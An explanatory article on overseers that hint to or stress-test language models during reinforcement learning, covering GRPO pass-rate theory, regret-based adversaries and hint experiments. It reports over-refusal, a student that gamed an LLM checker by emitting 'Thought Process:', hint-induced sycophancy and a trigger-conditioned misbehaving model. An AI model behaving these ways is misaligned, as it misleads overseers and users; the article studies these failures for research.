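# Adaptive overseers that choose between helping and stress-testing a model under training

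## What an adaptive overseer does

An adaptive overseer is a person, program or AI model that watches another model, the student, during training and decides whether to help or challenge it based on the student's current performance. Help can be a hint, a partial solution or an easier task. A challenge can be a harder task or a stress test, which is an input designed to make the student fail. Researchers have mostly studied helping and challenging separately, with some building systems that give language models hints and others building systems that attack them. Only a few experiments have given both jobs to one overseer.

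Suppose the student is a language model that must find every real solution of x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0, and all eight of its attempts are wrong. After reading those attempts, an overseer might add a hint to the prompt suggesting the substitution t = x². *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this hint as an illustration. The student still has to solve the quadratic in t and then recover x. Later in training, the student gets the equation right every time and gains nothing from more practice on it. The overseer could then pose a harder problem by asking for which values of k the equation x⁴ − kx² + 1 = 0 has four real solutions. Or it could keep the original equation and add a message from a user who wrongly insists that there are only two solutions. This leaves the mathematics unchanged but tests whether the student will stand by an answer it knows how to get.

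In Zhang and colleagues' system, the overseer is a language model with fixed weights. Every ten training steps, it searches the log of the student's recent attempts, diagnoses why the student is failing, and revises the help included in the student's prompts for the next ten steps. All of this help is removed for the final test. The overseer can give more or less help, but it never attacks the student.

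### How a student learns from a checker

Most of the helping systems rely on reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The student writes an answer, and a program either compares it with a reference solution or runs the student's code against a set of tests. The program returns a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training adjusts the student's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that the method spread because the reward is inexpensive and needs no human graders. They also document how often the checkers are wrong. A program that matches strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2".

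Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train the student on these rewards. The student attempts the same task several times, producing a rollout group. GRPO makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight attempts at the equation succeed, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces the two successes and discourages the six failures. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the student learns nothing because every attempt's score equals the average.

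GRPO provides no training signal on a task when the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 0 or 1. The signal is strongest when the pass rate is near one half. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that the tasks a student always fails are often the ones that would extend its abilities most. A hint can restore the signal on such a task by turning some of the failures into successes, but a hint that gives away too much turns them all into successes and removes the signal again.

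### Difficulty, information and hostility

An overseer can change how difficult the task is, what information comes with it, and how adversarial the input is. Easing any of these tends to raise the pass rate, but each leaves the student with something different still to learn.

The first thing a teacher can adjust is difficulty. An easier equation related to the one above is t² − 3t + 1 = 0. A student that practises on it gets better at quadratics by its own efforts, but never meets the step it failed on. Teachers who use easier tasks hope that the skill will carry over to the harder one. Ordering tasks this way is usually called a curriculum. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with Quick Chess, a game for introducing children to chess. The first subgame has a five-by-five board and only pawns. The second adds the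 king, which the child must learn to keep alive. The game changes between stages, but the child is never told which moves to make.

A hint temporarily adds a sentence to the prompt but leaves the equation and the checker unchanged. Temporary help of this kind is called a scaffold, and reducing it as the student becomes able to do without it is called fading. This approach assumes that success with the hint will carry over to the same task without it, so the fair test is an unaided evaluation, with every scaffold removed.

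Two hints can produce the same pass rate and still differ greatly on that test. Xia and colleagues give the example of a student that can't simplify an expression. The hint "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy the student might have found itself, while a hint stating that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) does the critical step for it. They distinguish such hints by measuring hint reliance, which is how much more probability the student assigns to a correct attempt with the hint in the prompt than without it. If reliance is near zero, the student could plausibly have written the same solution without the hint, but if it is high, training may mostly be teaching the student to use hints.

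Whether an input is hostile depends on who chose it and why. Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or by another model, for inputs that make a model misbehave. When a model does the searching, it is called the attacker, and the model under test is called the defender. Training the two against each other is a form of co-training. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the defender fail. A defender can bring that score to zero by refusing everything, so it is also necessary to measure over-refusal, the number of harmless requests the defender refuses.

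Making an attack milder helps the defender only by reducing the pressure on it. Suppose a defender should refuse to explain how to build a weapon. An attacker might ask outright, bury the request in a short story, or try thousands of phrasings until one works. The defender should refuse in every case, so a milder attack doesn't simplify the task the way playing with only pawns simplifies chess, and it doesn't tell the defender anything useful. Milder attacks also differ from hints in a way that matters for everything an overseer does. Hints are gone once the model is in use, so a model trained on them will have less help than it practised with. Attackers will be present, however, and a model trained on mild attacks may face worse ones.

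Interventions don't always fit a single category. Some systems show the student the opening of a reference solution, which gives it information but also shortens the problem left to solve. The insistent user's claim about the equation is also information, though false, and it is hostile because of its purpose.

### Where the two ideas come from

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced the word "scaffolding" to psychology in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*. They watched a tutor teach children aged three to five to build a wooden pyramid that was at first too difficult for them, and they used the term for the process that let a child complete a task "beyond his unassisted efforts". Their list of what a tutor does separates some of the kinds of help above. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces the list from a 1990 book by Barbara Rogoff, with separate entries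 for simplifying the task, marking where the child's work departs from the ideal solution, and demonstrating the act. The list also includes holding the child's interest and controlling frustration, which have no obvious counterpart in a model that learns from a checker.

Later writers connected this work to the ideas of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934. Vygotsky (2017), in *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, a recent translation, describes two children who both score a mental age of seven on an ordinary test, which measures only unaided work. With leading questions and demonstrations, one of them solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as seven and a half. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and with guidance the zone of proximate development, better known in English as the zone of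 proximal development.

According to Hendrick in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the 1976 paper didn't cite Vygotsky, and the connection came afterwards. Vygotsky may still have influenced the work, since Pea, who was a student in Bruner's laboratory at Oxford around 1975, recalls the group reading him in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004). Pea also traces the term "fading" to Collins, Brown and Newman in 1989, and insists that support that never fades is not scaffolding. Someone who can do a job only with a tool has shown only what person and tool can do together. The same applies to language models, and Zhang and colleagues, who cite both Vygotsky and the 1976 paper, accordingly test their students without scaffolds.

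Adversarial training for alignment addresses a different worry, that a model could perform well throughout training and then do something terrible on an input that training never contained. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on Paul Christiano's proposal to train an adversary to find inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and to penalise the model for what the adversary finds. Some dangerous situations can't be constructed in advance because nobody can write out a future event in full detail. The "relaxed" version therefore lets the adversary submit a description of a situation, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input, and an overseer judges how likely the model would be to misbehave if the description came true.

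"Unacceptable" here means doing something terrible, so an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. The tutor in 1976 wanted a finished pyramid, while Hubinger's adversary checks only whether the builder does something terrible along the way. An overseer that draws on both therefore has to distinguish two kinds of failure. A student that can't solve the equation needs teaching, but a hint about substitution won't help a student that solves it and then gives in to the insistent user. Over-refusal also needs its own measurement, because a model that declines every request is acceptable in Hubinger's sense but useless.

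### What the overseer has to find out

The overseer then has to decide when to switch. Zhang and colleagues tell theirs to start withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than half the time without it, a threshold they describe as a heuristic. In *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (2026), where a teacher model takes over parts of the student's attempts, the teacher's interventions fell from about 16% to about 5% over training as the two models grew more alike. A teacher that stays too long can penalize correct moves. In *RetireOPD* (2026), a student in a simulated household correctly moves towards the microwave on its way to completing the task, but the teacher that scores its actions marks the move down heavily. A teacher can also step in too early, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) measures this by counting how often a teacher model interrupts students who would have reached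 the right answer alone.

Human tutoring has no settled rule for when to help that an adaptive overseer could copy. The classic rule is to give more help after failure and less after success, and it rests on a 1978 experiment with 32 children. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds and found no benefit to the children's independent work. David Wood, who ran the original experiment, had already come to doubt that anyone can say in advance when a tutor should step in. Hendrick quotes him as writing, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore."

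Any such rule also assumes that the overseer knows how competent the student is. A pass rate shows how often a student fails but not why, so Zhang and colleagues' overseer reads individual attempts and tests the student on reserved tasks with and without help. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a language model to tutor simulated students of several types. The tutor is never told which type it has and must infer the student's needs from the student's replies. The pass rate itself can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report on a checker that wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. An overseer relying on that checker would underestimate the student on hard problems, where it already expected weakness, and would give hints to a student that had already solved the problem.

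The difficulty is worse when the overseer attacks, because an attacker that finds no failures may have missed them. Hubinger, following Christiano, imagines a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. No adversary could produce that input during training, though someone might publish it afterwards.

The student's gains may not last once the help stops. Pea had the same concern about pupils using science software, and compared them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its owner's unconscious cues. The student may also learn something other than the task, since GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker was a language model that tended to accept phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning.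 By the end of training, 94% of the student's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Guidance could create a similar loophole. A student that earns rewards by following hints might learn the substitution that solves x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0, or it might learn that doing what the prompt suggests earns rewards. The second lesson would be a step towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy. Only experiments can settle whether training with hints has this effect. If it does, the student could drop two correct solutions to the equation because a user insists on it.

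## When theory says to help and when to challenge

Because a GRPO student learns only from rollout groups that contain both successes and failures, an overseer can start by working out how likely such a group is. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, then all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all of them pass with probability p^G. Every other outcome is mixed, so the chance of a mixed group is

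u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight attempts per group, a student with a 2% pass rate produces a mixed group about 15% of the time. This rises to 99% at a 50% pass rate, then falls to 34% at a 95% pass rate and 0.8% at 99.9%.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes training on such groups as passing through a gate that is either open or closed. GRPO usually scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight passes, it scores about 2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38. If four pass, each success scores 1 and each failure scores −1. The average squared score is 1 in both cases, so a group with a single success can move the student about as much as an evenly split one. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the scores are 0 and the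 gate is closed.

### Moving the pass rate towards the middle

The formula is symmetric around a pass rate of one half, so help and attacks can both restore the signal. A hint that lifts the pass rate on a difficult equation from 2% to 30% raises the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 94%. An insistent user who lowers the pass rate on a mastered equation from 99.9% to 70% raises that chance from 0.8% to 94%.

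An overseer could also ask for more attempts. Liao and colleagues attribute uniform groups to small samples, since the student may well be able to solve the task but rarely does so within eight tries. At a pass rate of 2%, a group is mixed 48% of the time with 32 attempts and 92% of the time with 128. On such a task, a hint mainly saves computation. Extra attempts can't help if the student's pass rate is exactly zero.

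The right amount of help changes as the student learns. A hint that once produced a 30% pass rate may later produce 95%, which lowers the chance of a mixed group from 94% to 34%. Liao and colleagues prove that no fixed choice of hints stays best throughout training, unless the student's pass rate with those hints never changes. They also show that, for a given average pass rate, varying the strength of hints at random makes mixed groups less likely. In the extreme case, half the groups get a useless hint and half get the full solution, so no group is mixed even though the average pass rate is 50%.

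Averages over many tasks can hide the same problem. If a student always solves half the tasks in a class and never solves the other half, its average pass rate of 50% looks ideal, though none of the tasks gives any signal. Zhang and colleagues account for this by averaging p(1 − p), the variance of a single reward, over the tasks in a class. They then consider a strategy that raises every task's pass rate by the same amount, moving the class average from s to σ. The signal increases only if σ lies between s and 1 − s. For a class at 30%, raising the average to 50% gives the most signal, and raising it to 60% still gives more than no help, but raising it beyond 70% gives less. If the average starts above 50%, any such help reduces the signal.

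Zhang and colleagues apply this only to help, but the same algebra applies to challenges. For a class with an average pass rate of 90%, an attack that lowers every pass rate equally increases the signal as long as the average stays above 10%. The simplest rule for an adaptive overseer is therefore to help the student when it passes less than half the time and challenge it when it passes more. The assumption of an equal shift is an idealization, as Zhang and colleagues note, because a shared strategy may not help with the hardest tasks, which need their own hints.

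### The most that one update can teach

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, also arrive at one half, but with a different method. They calculate how much a single update can reduce the training loss, which combines the student's expected reward with a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for moving away from its previous behaviour.

For a small step, the gain in reward grows in proportion to the size of the step, while the penalty grows with its square. There is therefore a best step, and taking it reduces the loss on a task by about

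(1/2β) · gᵀF⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of the pass rate, meaning the direction in which changing the student's weights raises it fastest. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the weights alters the student's outputs. The last step uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics. It implies that any unbiased estimate of the pass rate has a variance of at least gᵀF⁻¹g. The reward from one attempt is such an estimate, because it is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p(1 − p). The loss on the task can therefore fall by at most

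p(1 − p) / 2β.

This ceiling is highest at a pass rate of 50%. It is about 13 times lower at 2% and about 250 times lower at 99.9%.

The derivation assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that GRPO does not divide scores by the standard deviation. It also assumes that the penalty compares the student with its weights just before the update, and that the step is small enough for the approximations to hold. A longer version covers several updates with clipping, which stops an attempt from contributing once its probability has changed by a set proportion. That version adds limits on the step size and on the curvature of the penalty, and the ceiling still peaks at one half.

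The one-step bound is very loose. Li and colleagues train with β = 0.001, which puts the ceiling at 125 for a pass rate of one half, though the loss on such a task can't fall by more than 0.5. The version with clipping is far tighter. With a clipping limit of 0.2, its ceiling at the same pass rate is no higher than 0.1. Neither version guarantees that an update will come close to the ceiling, so an overseer can use them only to see how the ceiling changes with the pass rate. Li and colleagues found some experimental support for that pattern when they held a small model at target pass rates between 25% and 75%, and it did best at 50%.

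### Whether success with a hint carries over

All of this describes the student while the hint is in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't model the effect on the student's unaided performance. Taken literally, the analysis would favour showing a useful hint every time, but they cap how often hints appear because a student that always sees one may come to depend on it.

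Xia and colleagues connect aided and unaided success through hint reliance, which they calculate as the logarithm of a correct attempt's probability with the hint divided by its probability without it. Let p_h be the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it. The probability of writing one particular correct solution with the hint equals p_h times that solution's share of all correct hinted attempts. Without the hint, it equals p times the solution's share of all correct unaided attempts. Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives

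reliance = log(p_h / p) + log(share with hint / share without hint).

Averaging over the correct hinted attempts turns the last term into a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative. The average reliance, ρ, is therefore at least log(p_h / p), which rearranges to

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ).

For example, an overseer might choose between two hints for a problem that a student solves 2% of the time unaided. The first hint sets up the algebra and raises the pass rate to 50%, with an average reliance of 6. About 99% of groups would then be mixed, but the bound guarantees an unaided pass rate of only 0.5 × e⁻⁶, or 0.12%. The second hint only names a strategy and raises the pass rate to 12.5%, with a reliance of 2. Only 66% of groups would be mixed, but the guaranteed unaided pass rate is 1.7%, close to the true 2%. About 3.2 of the algebra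 hint's 6 units of reliance come from the higher pass rate, and the other 2.8 come from solutions that differ from those the student writes alone.

The bound applies to the student's current unaided pass rate, p, so it does not predict how much training with the hint will raise p. If training raises p_h while ρ stays the same, the guaranteed minimum for p rises too, but the proof does not show that this will happen. A hint that helps a lot must also have high reliance, since ρ can't be lower than log(p_h / p). If a student solves a task once in a million attempts, any hint that raises its pass rate to 50% has a reliance of at least 13. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing on tasks like this, where hints are most needed.

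Xia and colleagues also train their hint writer on a slightly different quantity. The hint writer's reward is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by a weight that shrinks as reliance grows, but they first divide reliance by the solution's length in tokens (words or parts of words). If the solutions in the example above are 600 tokens long, the weights are 0.97 for the algebra hint and 0.99 for the strategy hint. The total rewards are about 0.96 and 0.65, so the hint writer would learn to prefer the algebra hint, even though its guaranteed pass rate is about a fourteenth of the strategy hint's. In Xia and colleagues' training runs, the weight still kept reliance down, and unaided accuracy improved.

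Reliance can rise for superficial reasons. Xia and colleagues found that introducing the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" led the student to begin with words like "Given the hint". A student with no hint is unlikely to write that, so reliance rose regardless of reasoning quality. They therefore add the hint to the prompt without an introduction. A hint writer trained to keep reliance low can still give the answer away. One hint that Xia and colleagues present as conceptual, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, mentions "a result just above 25", and the diagonal is exactly 25 long.

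### Giving the overseer a goal

An overseer that sets challenges needs a goal of its own, and the obvious one, minimizing the student's reward, leads it to set impossible tasks. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a student together with an adversary. In simulated robotics, the adversary might push on a robot's joints or change the friction of the floor. Its reward is the student's reward with the sign reversed. The two train in turns, and each stays fixed while the other learns.

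*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how adversarial training can fail in a driving simulation. The student must merge onto a highway, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 rounds, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the student could enter it. The student could only drive to the end of the ramp, and its reward stayed at the minimum for the rest of training.

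PAIRED, a 2020 method by Michael Dennis and colleagues, rewards the adversary for regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best return anyone could achieve in a task and the return the student achieves now. An impossible task has no regret, because the best achievable return is as bad as the student's. RRL-Stack, the method of Huang and colleagues, includes both goals as special cases. Its adversary maximises

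α × (−current return) + (1 − α) × (best achievable return),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The table applies this to three invented tasks.

| Task | Current return | Best achievable return | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Hard but solvable | 3 | 9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 1, the adversary behaves as in RARL and picks the impossible task. With α = 0, it picks the easy task. With α = 0.5, its score is half the regret, and it picks the hard task. In this example, it picks the hard task for any α between 1/7 and 3/4.

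The useful range of α was narrower when Huang and colleagues trained a student to land a simulated spacecraft while the adversary delayed its commands. Students trained with α at 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays. Those trained at 0 were fragile, and those trained at 0.6 or 1 became too cautious.

When α is 0, the student's current return drops out of the formula, so the adversary picks the task with the highest achievable return whether or not the student can do it. This doesn't make the adversary a helper, because no value of α between 0 and 1 rewards it for the student's success. The formula covers only how hard to challenge a student, so an overseer that also gives hints would need another term.

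Huang and colleagues can also set α automatically. Each round, they calculate two gradients for the adversary, one in the direction that would hurt the student most and one in the direction that would most raise the best achievable return. They choose the α that makes the weighted sum of the two gradients as short as possible, then smooth it over time. This gives more weight to the shorter gradient. For example, if the gradients are at right angles and the one that hurts the student is three times as long, α is 0.1, and a small step along the combined direction improves both terms equally. In the spacecraft task, automatic tuning did about as well as the best fixed values. However, it balances the adversary's two goals without testing whether the student is ready for more.

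The "Stackelberg" in the title refers to a game in which one player commits first and the other responds. Huang and colleagues argue that this matches deployment, where developers fix a model before anyone attacks it. They therefore train the student to account for how the adversary would respond to each change in the student's behaviour. Training became steadier, but the extra calculation uses a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. This is manageable for the small networks in these experiments, but for a network of seven billion parameters the full matrix would have about 49 billion billion entries. A version for language models would therefore need approximations, which they leave to future work.

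Impossible tasks are mostly not a problem when the student's job is to refuse dangerous requests, because the student can always refuse. The best achievable return is therefore the same for every attack. Adding a constant doesn't change which attack scores highest, and an adversary with any α above 0 would choose the same one. This makes the RARL goal less of a mistake for safety attacks than for driving or mathematics. The goal can still leave a GRPO student without a training signal, because an attack that always succeeds produces groups in which every attempt fails.

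### Letting the adversary improve gradually

Another solution is to start with an incompetent adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) controls the adversary's skill with a parameter called temperature. The adversary chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(harm / temperature), where harm is how much the action would lower the student's score. Suppose the adversary can send either a gust of wind that lowers the score by two points or a harmless breeze. At a temperature of 10, it picks the gust 55% of the time, which is close to random. At a temperature of 1, it picks the gust 88% of the time, and at 0.2, almost always.

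Training begins at a high temperature, which the system lowers in small steps as long as the student's average return stays above a threshold. In a task with a hopping robot, the temperature fell while the student was above the threshold, and stopped falling or rose when the student dropped below it. By the end, the adversary is close to fully rational, as in RARL. Of the adversarial methods here, this one comes closest to an overseer that matches its challenge to the student's competence.

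Reddi and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated control tasks. To measure performance, they froze each finished student and trained a new adversary against it. To measure robustness, they removed the adversary and varied conditions such as mass and friction. Compared with students trained without an adversary, the gradual curriculum's students performed 4.2% better and were 48.7% more robust, while RARL students performed 5.7% worse and were 10.1% more robust. In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot trained with the curriculum learned to anchor one leg to the ground and push forward with the others. It could withstand wind four times as strong as in training, while the RARL robot settled on a poor strategy.

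The way they weakened the adversary mattered. When they limited the force of its actions instead of its rationality, and raised the limit on a similar automatic schedule, students performed 14.7% worse than those trained without an adversary and were 3.3% less robust. An overseer for a language model would face a similar choice between a clumsy attacker with every technique available and a skilled attacker limited to a few. These robot experiments can't show which would be better. The designers also made the hardest judgement themselves, by setting the threshold by hand. For the hopping robot they chose a return of 5, because anything below that meant the student was failing badly.

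A more common way to keep attacks fair is to limit how much they can change the input. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which the attacker looks for the change within a fixed size limit that most alters the model's output. This usually keeps image tasks solvable, because a photograph of a cat with faint noise added still shows a cat. It works poorly for text, because adding the single word "not" to a question reverses the correct answer, while a long paraphrase may leave it unchanged.

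### Where the formulas mislead

Regret and GRPO's training signal are often highest on different tasks. If a task is solvable and the reward is 0 or 1, the best achievable return is 1 and regret is 1 − p, where p is the student's pass rate. Regret is therefore highest at a pass rate of zero, where GRPO learns nothing. At a pass rate of 2%, regret is 0.98, but only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain the mix of passes and failures that GRPO needs. At 50%, regret is 0.5 and nearly every group is mixed. An overseer that maximised regret would keep giving a GRPO student tasks it always fails.

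The overseer could get around this by choosing tasks with high regret, then adding hints until the student passes about half its attempts. Regret would show what the student still has to learn, and the hints would let the student learn it now. This is an inference from separate theories about helping and attacking. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues analyse the combination.

Nobody knows the best achievable return in advance, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent, the oracle, in each environment the adversary creates. If the oracle falls short of the best return, the estimated regret is too low. Suppose the oracle gets stuck on the hard task in the table and reaches a return of 4 when 9 is possible. The apparent regret falls from 6 to 1, the same as for the easy task, and the overseer no longer has a reason to prefer the hard one. Mathematics problems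 with correct answer keys seem to avoid this error because a reference solution shows that full marks are possible. If the key is wrong, a student that solves the problem correctly keeps scoring 0, and the apparent regret stays at 1.

Regret can also stall when the oracle has information that the student lacks. Suppose a room has two doors, with a reward behind one of them and nothing to indicate which. A student that trains in many such rooms can only guess, so its average return is 0.5. An oracle that trains in just one room soon learns which door to open and gets a return of 1. The regret is 0.5, and more training will not reduce it. If the student's regret is below 0.5 everywhere else, the overseer will keep sending it back to rooms like this, where it has nothing to learn.

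Guessing causes a similar problem for the mixed-outcome formula. Suppose the overseer asks for a yes or no answer to whether x⁴ − 2.1x² + 1 = 0 has four real solutions. A student that understands nothing about quartic equations passes half the time by guessing. Its groups contain both passes and failures 99% of the time, the same as for a student that has half learned the method, and GRPO reinforces the lucky guesses. The formula doesn't capture why rewards vary, so attempts that succeed only by copying a hint can give just as strong a signal.

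A more basic limit is that training signal and regret can both understate the importance of rare, serious failures. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time on some kind of request gives almost no training signal, and its regret is only 0.001, so an overseer using either measure would move on to something else. But if the model receives a million such requests a day, it fails a thousand times a day, and if each failure means helping someone build a weapon, this may be the most important thing left to train. The failures are also hard to find, since an overseer would need about 690 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing one.

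Increasing the penalty for failure doesn't solve this under standard GRPO. If a group of eight contains one failure, that failure scores −2.65 whether the penalty is one point or a thousand, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The overseer therefore has to account for severity when it chooses inputs. This is the strongest theoretical reason to attack a student that already seems competent. If an attacker finds a phrasing that makes the same failure happen 30% of the time, 94% of groups will contain both successes and failures, and the student can learn from them. The improvement may not transfer to ordinary phrasings, and the bound that Xia and colleagues prove covers only transfer from hinted to unhinted prompts.

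Some failures will be too rare or too well hidden for any attacker to find. Schott and colleagues describe a different protection, the safety shield, which checks each action the model chooses and replaces dangerous ones with safe alternatives. A shield works even if training never produced the failure, but someone must specify the danger beforehand.

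## Training experiments that give help

Theory suggests giving a student enough help to pass about half its attempts, but it doesn't establish how an overseer would find that amount or whether the student would do better once the help is removed. Several groups have built overseers to find out. They train one student with help and another without it, then test both unaided. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check, and most of the students are small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

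### How much of the solution to show

The simplest overseer follows a preset schedule. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on problems it almost never solved, with the first half of a written solution in each prompt. When the model stopped improving, the help was cut to the first quarter and training continued. One problem gives an equation that a function f satisfies and asks for the possible values of f(1000). With the hint, the model knows that applying f twice returns the original number, that f leaves odd numbers unchanged, and that f either leaves an even number alone or swaps it with another even number. It only has to conclude that f(1000) can be any positive even number. After training, the model averaged 63.3% on five benchmarks without hints, up from 53.1%.

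The ten-point gain overstates the effect of the hints, because it is measured from before this round of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report 60.4% for the same model after 2,000 steps of training without hints, so the hints may have added only about three points.

A timetable also can't adjust for a student that has mastered one problem but is still stuck on another. Liao and colleagues' system, SAGE, uses a rule instead. The student first attempts each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, it gets a weak hint and tries again, then a stronger one, until an attempt succeeds or the hints run out. The next time the problem comes up, the student starts without a hint again, and gets no help if any of those attempts succeeds. Compared with GRPO, SAGE raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by between 1.2 and 2.0 points for three students.

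SAGE-Light, a version that uses less compute, checks each problem's pass rate once per epoch. It can strengthen a hint but never weakens one. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the student, it scored 68.9%, against 70.0% for SAGE and 68.7% for GRPO. The two versions of SAGE also differ in how quickly they react to failure, so never weakening hints may not explain the whole gap between them.

*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes the length of the hint proportional to how often the student fails without help. For models that read both images and text, the maximum is 20% of the solution, so a student that fails three-quarters of its attempts sees about 15%. The length also varies slightly at random.

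None of these rules predicts what a particular hint will do. SEELE, the system that Li and colleagues built around their analysis of the 50% pass rate, does this with item response theory. Psychologists use that theory to estimate how likely a person is to answer a test question correctly, given the person's ability and the question's difficulty. SEELE treats a problem with a longer hint as an easier question. If the prompt shows a share h of the solution, the predicted pass rate is

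b + (1 − b) / (1 + e^(−k(h + m))).

Here b is the chance of success by guessing, k is how sharply the pass rate climbs as the hint gets longer, and m is the student's ability relative to the problem. If b is 0, k is 10 and m is −0.6, the student would pass 3% of the time with a quarter of the solution, 27% with half and 82% with three-quarters. A pass rate of 50% requires h = 0.6, so SEELE would show 60% of the solution.

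SEELE has to estimate b, k and m while it trains the student, so it splits 32 attempts at each problem into four rounds of eight:

1. The first time a problem appears, the prompt shows nearly the whole solution.
2. SEELE records the pass rate, fits the curve and calculates which hint length should produce 50%.
3. The student makes eight attempts with a hint of that length, and SEELE refits the curve to all the rounds so far.
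4. After the fourth round, SEELE trains the student on all 32 attempts and saves the latest hint length as the starting point for the next time.

The first two rounds often missed the target, as expected with three unknowns and so little data. In the third and fourth rounds, the pass rate was close to 50%.

Li and colleagues trained on 22,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed. With their method, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 34.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.2% after GRPO and 25.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a student to copy reference solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 59.0% with their method, 55.7% after GRPO and 50.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The widely quoted ten-point gain over GRPO is for the smaller model, while the larger one gained 3.3 points.

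Most of the small model's gain didn't depend on prediction either. When every problem came with a hint of the same moderate length, the model reached up to 31.7%, about three-quarters of the way from GRPO to SEELE. Random lengths gave 32.1%, and fitting a straight line instead of the curve gave 33.1%. SEELE also trains the student, with a small weight, to reproduce the hints, so some of what the student learns may come from copying them.

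### What the hint should say

Showing the student the opening of a solution requires no decision about what information would help it. SAGE leaves that decision to the student, which reads the reference solution and writes a short plan that is added to the prompt for its own attempts. Liao and colleagues tested this on 4,500 problems that the student had never solved in earlier training. Plans from the current student worked better than plans from its untrained version or from a stronger model. Without hints, the student eventually got worse, apparently because it overfitted to the few problems it could solve.

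Xia and colleagues' system, HiLL, trains a separate hint-writer alongside the student. When all eight of the student's attempts at a problem fail, the hint-writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and proposes four hints. The student makes eight more attempts with each hint. HiLL scores a hint higher when these attempts include both passes and failures, and when the correct attempts rely less on the hint. The student learns from the attempts made with the best hint, while the hint-writer learns from the scores of all four. HiLL penalizes hints that leak the answer or a key intermediate result.

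Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.2% on mathematics with HiLL, 42.3% with SAGE and 41.1% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 24.6%, 23.9% and 21.9% respectively. With HiLL, both students also improved on two general reasoning tests, although they trained only on mathematics problems.

Xia and colleagues then removed the reliance term, so that the hint-writer's only goal was a mixture of passes and failures. Accuracy fell to 42.7% for Qwen and 23.7% for Llama, and hint reliance rose steadily during training. The hints also changed. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, the full system wrote an 18-word hint that suggested expressing the point using a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. The system without the reliance term wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and described which equations to solve. The long hint raised the pass rate to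 38% and the short one only to 13%, so an overseer that judged hints by immediate success would have picked the long one.

The accuracy differences are small, and Xia and colleagues report each student's best result from checks every 50 steps, which can exaggerate small gains. Each HiLL training step also took 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step with Qwen and 3.8 times as long with Llama. The accuracy comparison doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same computing time.

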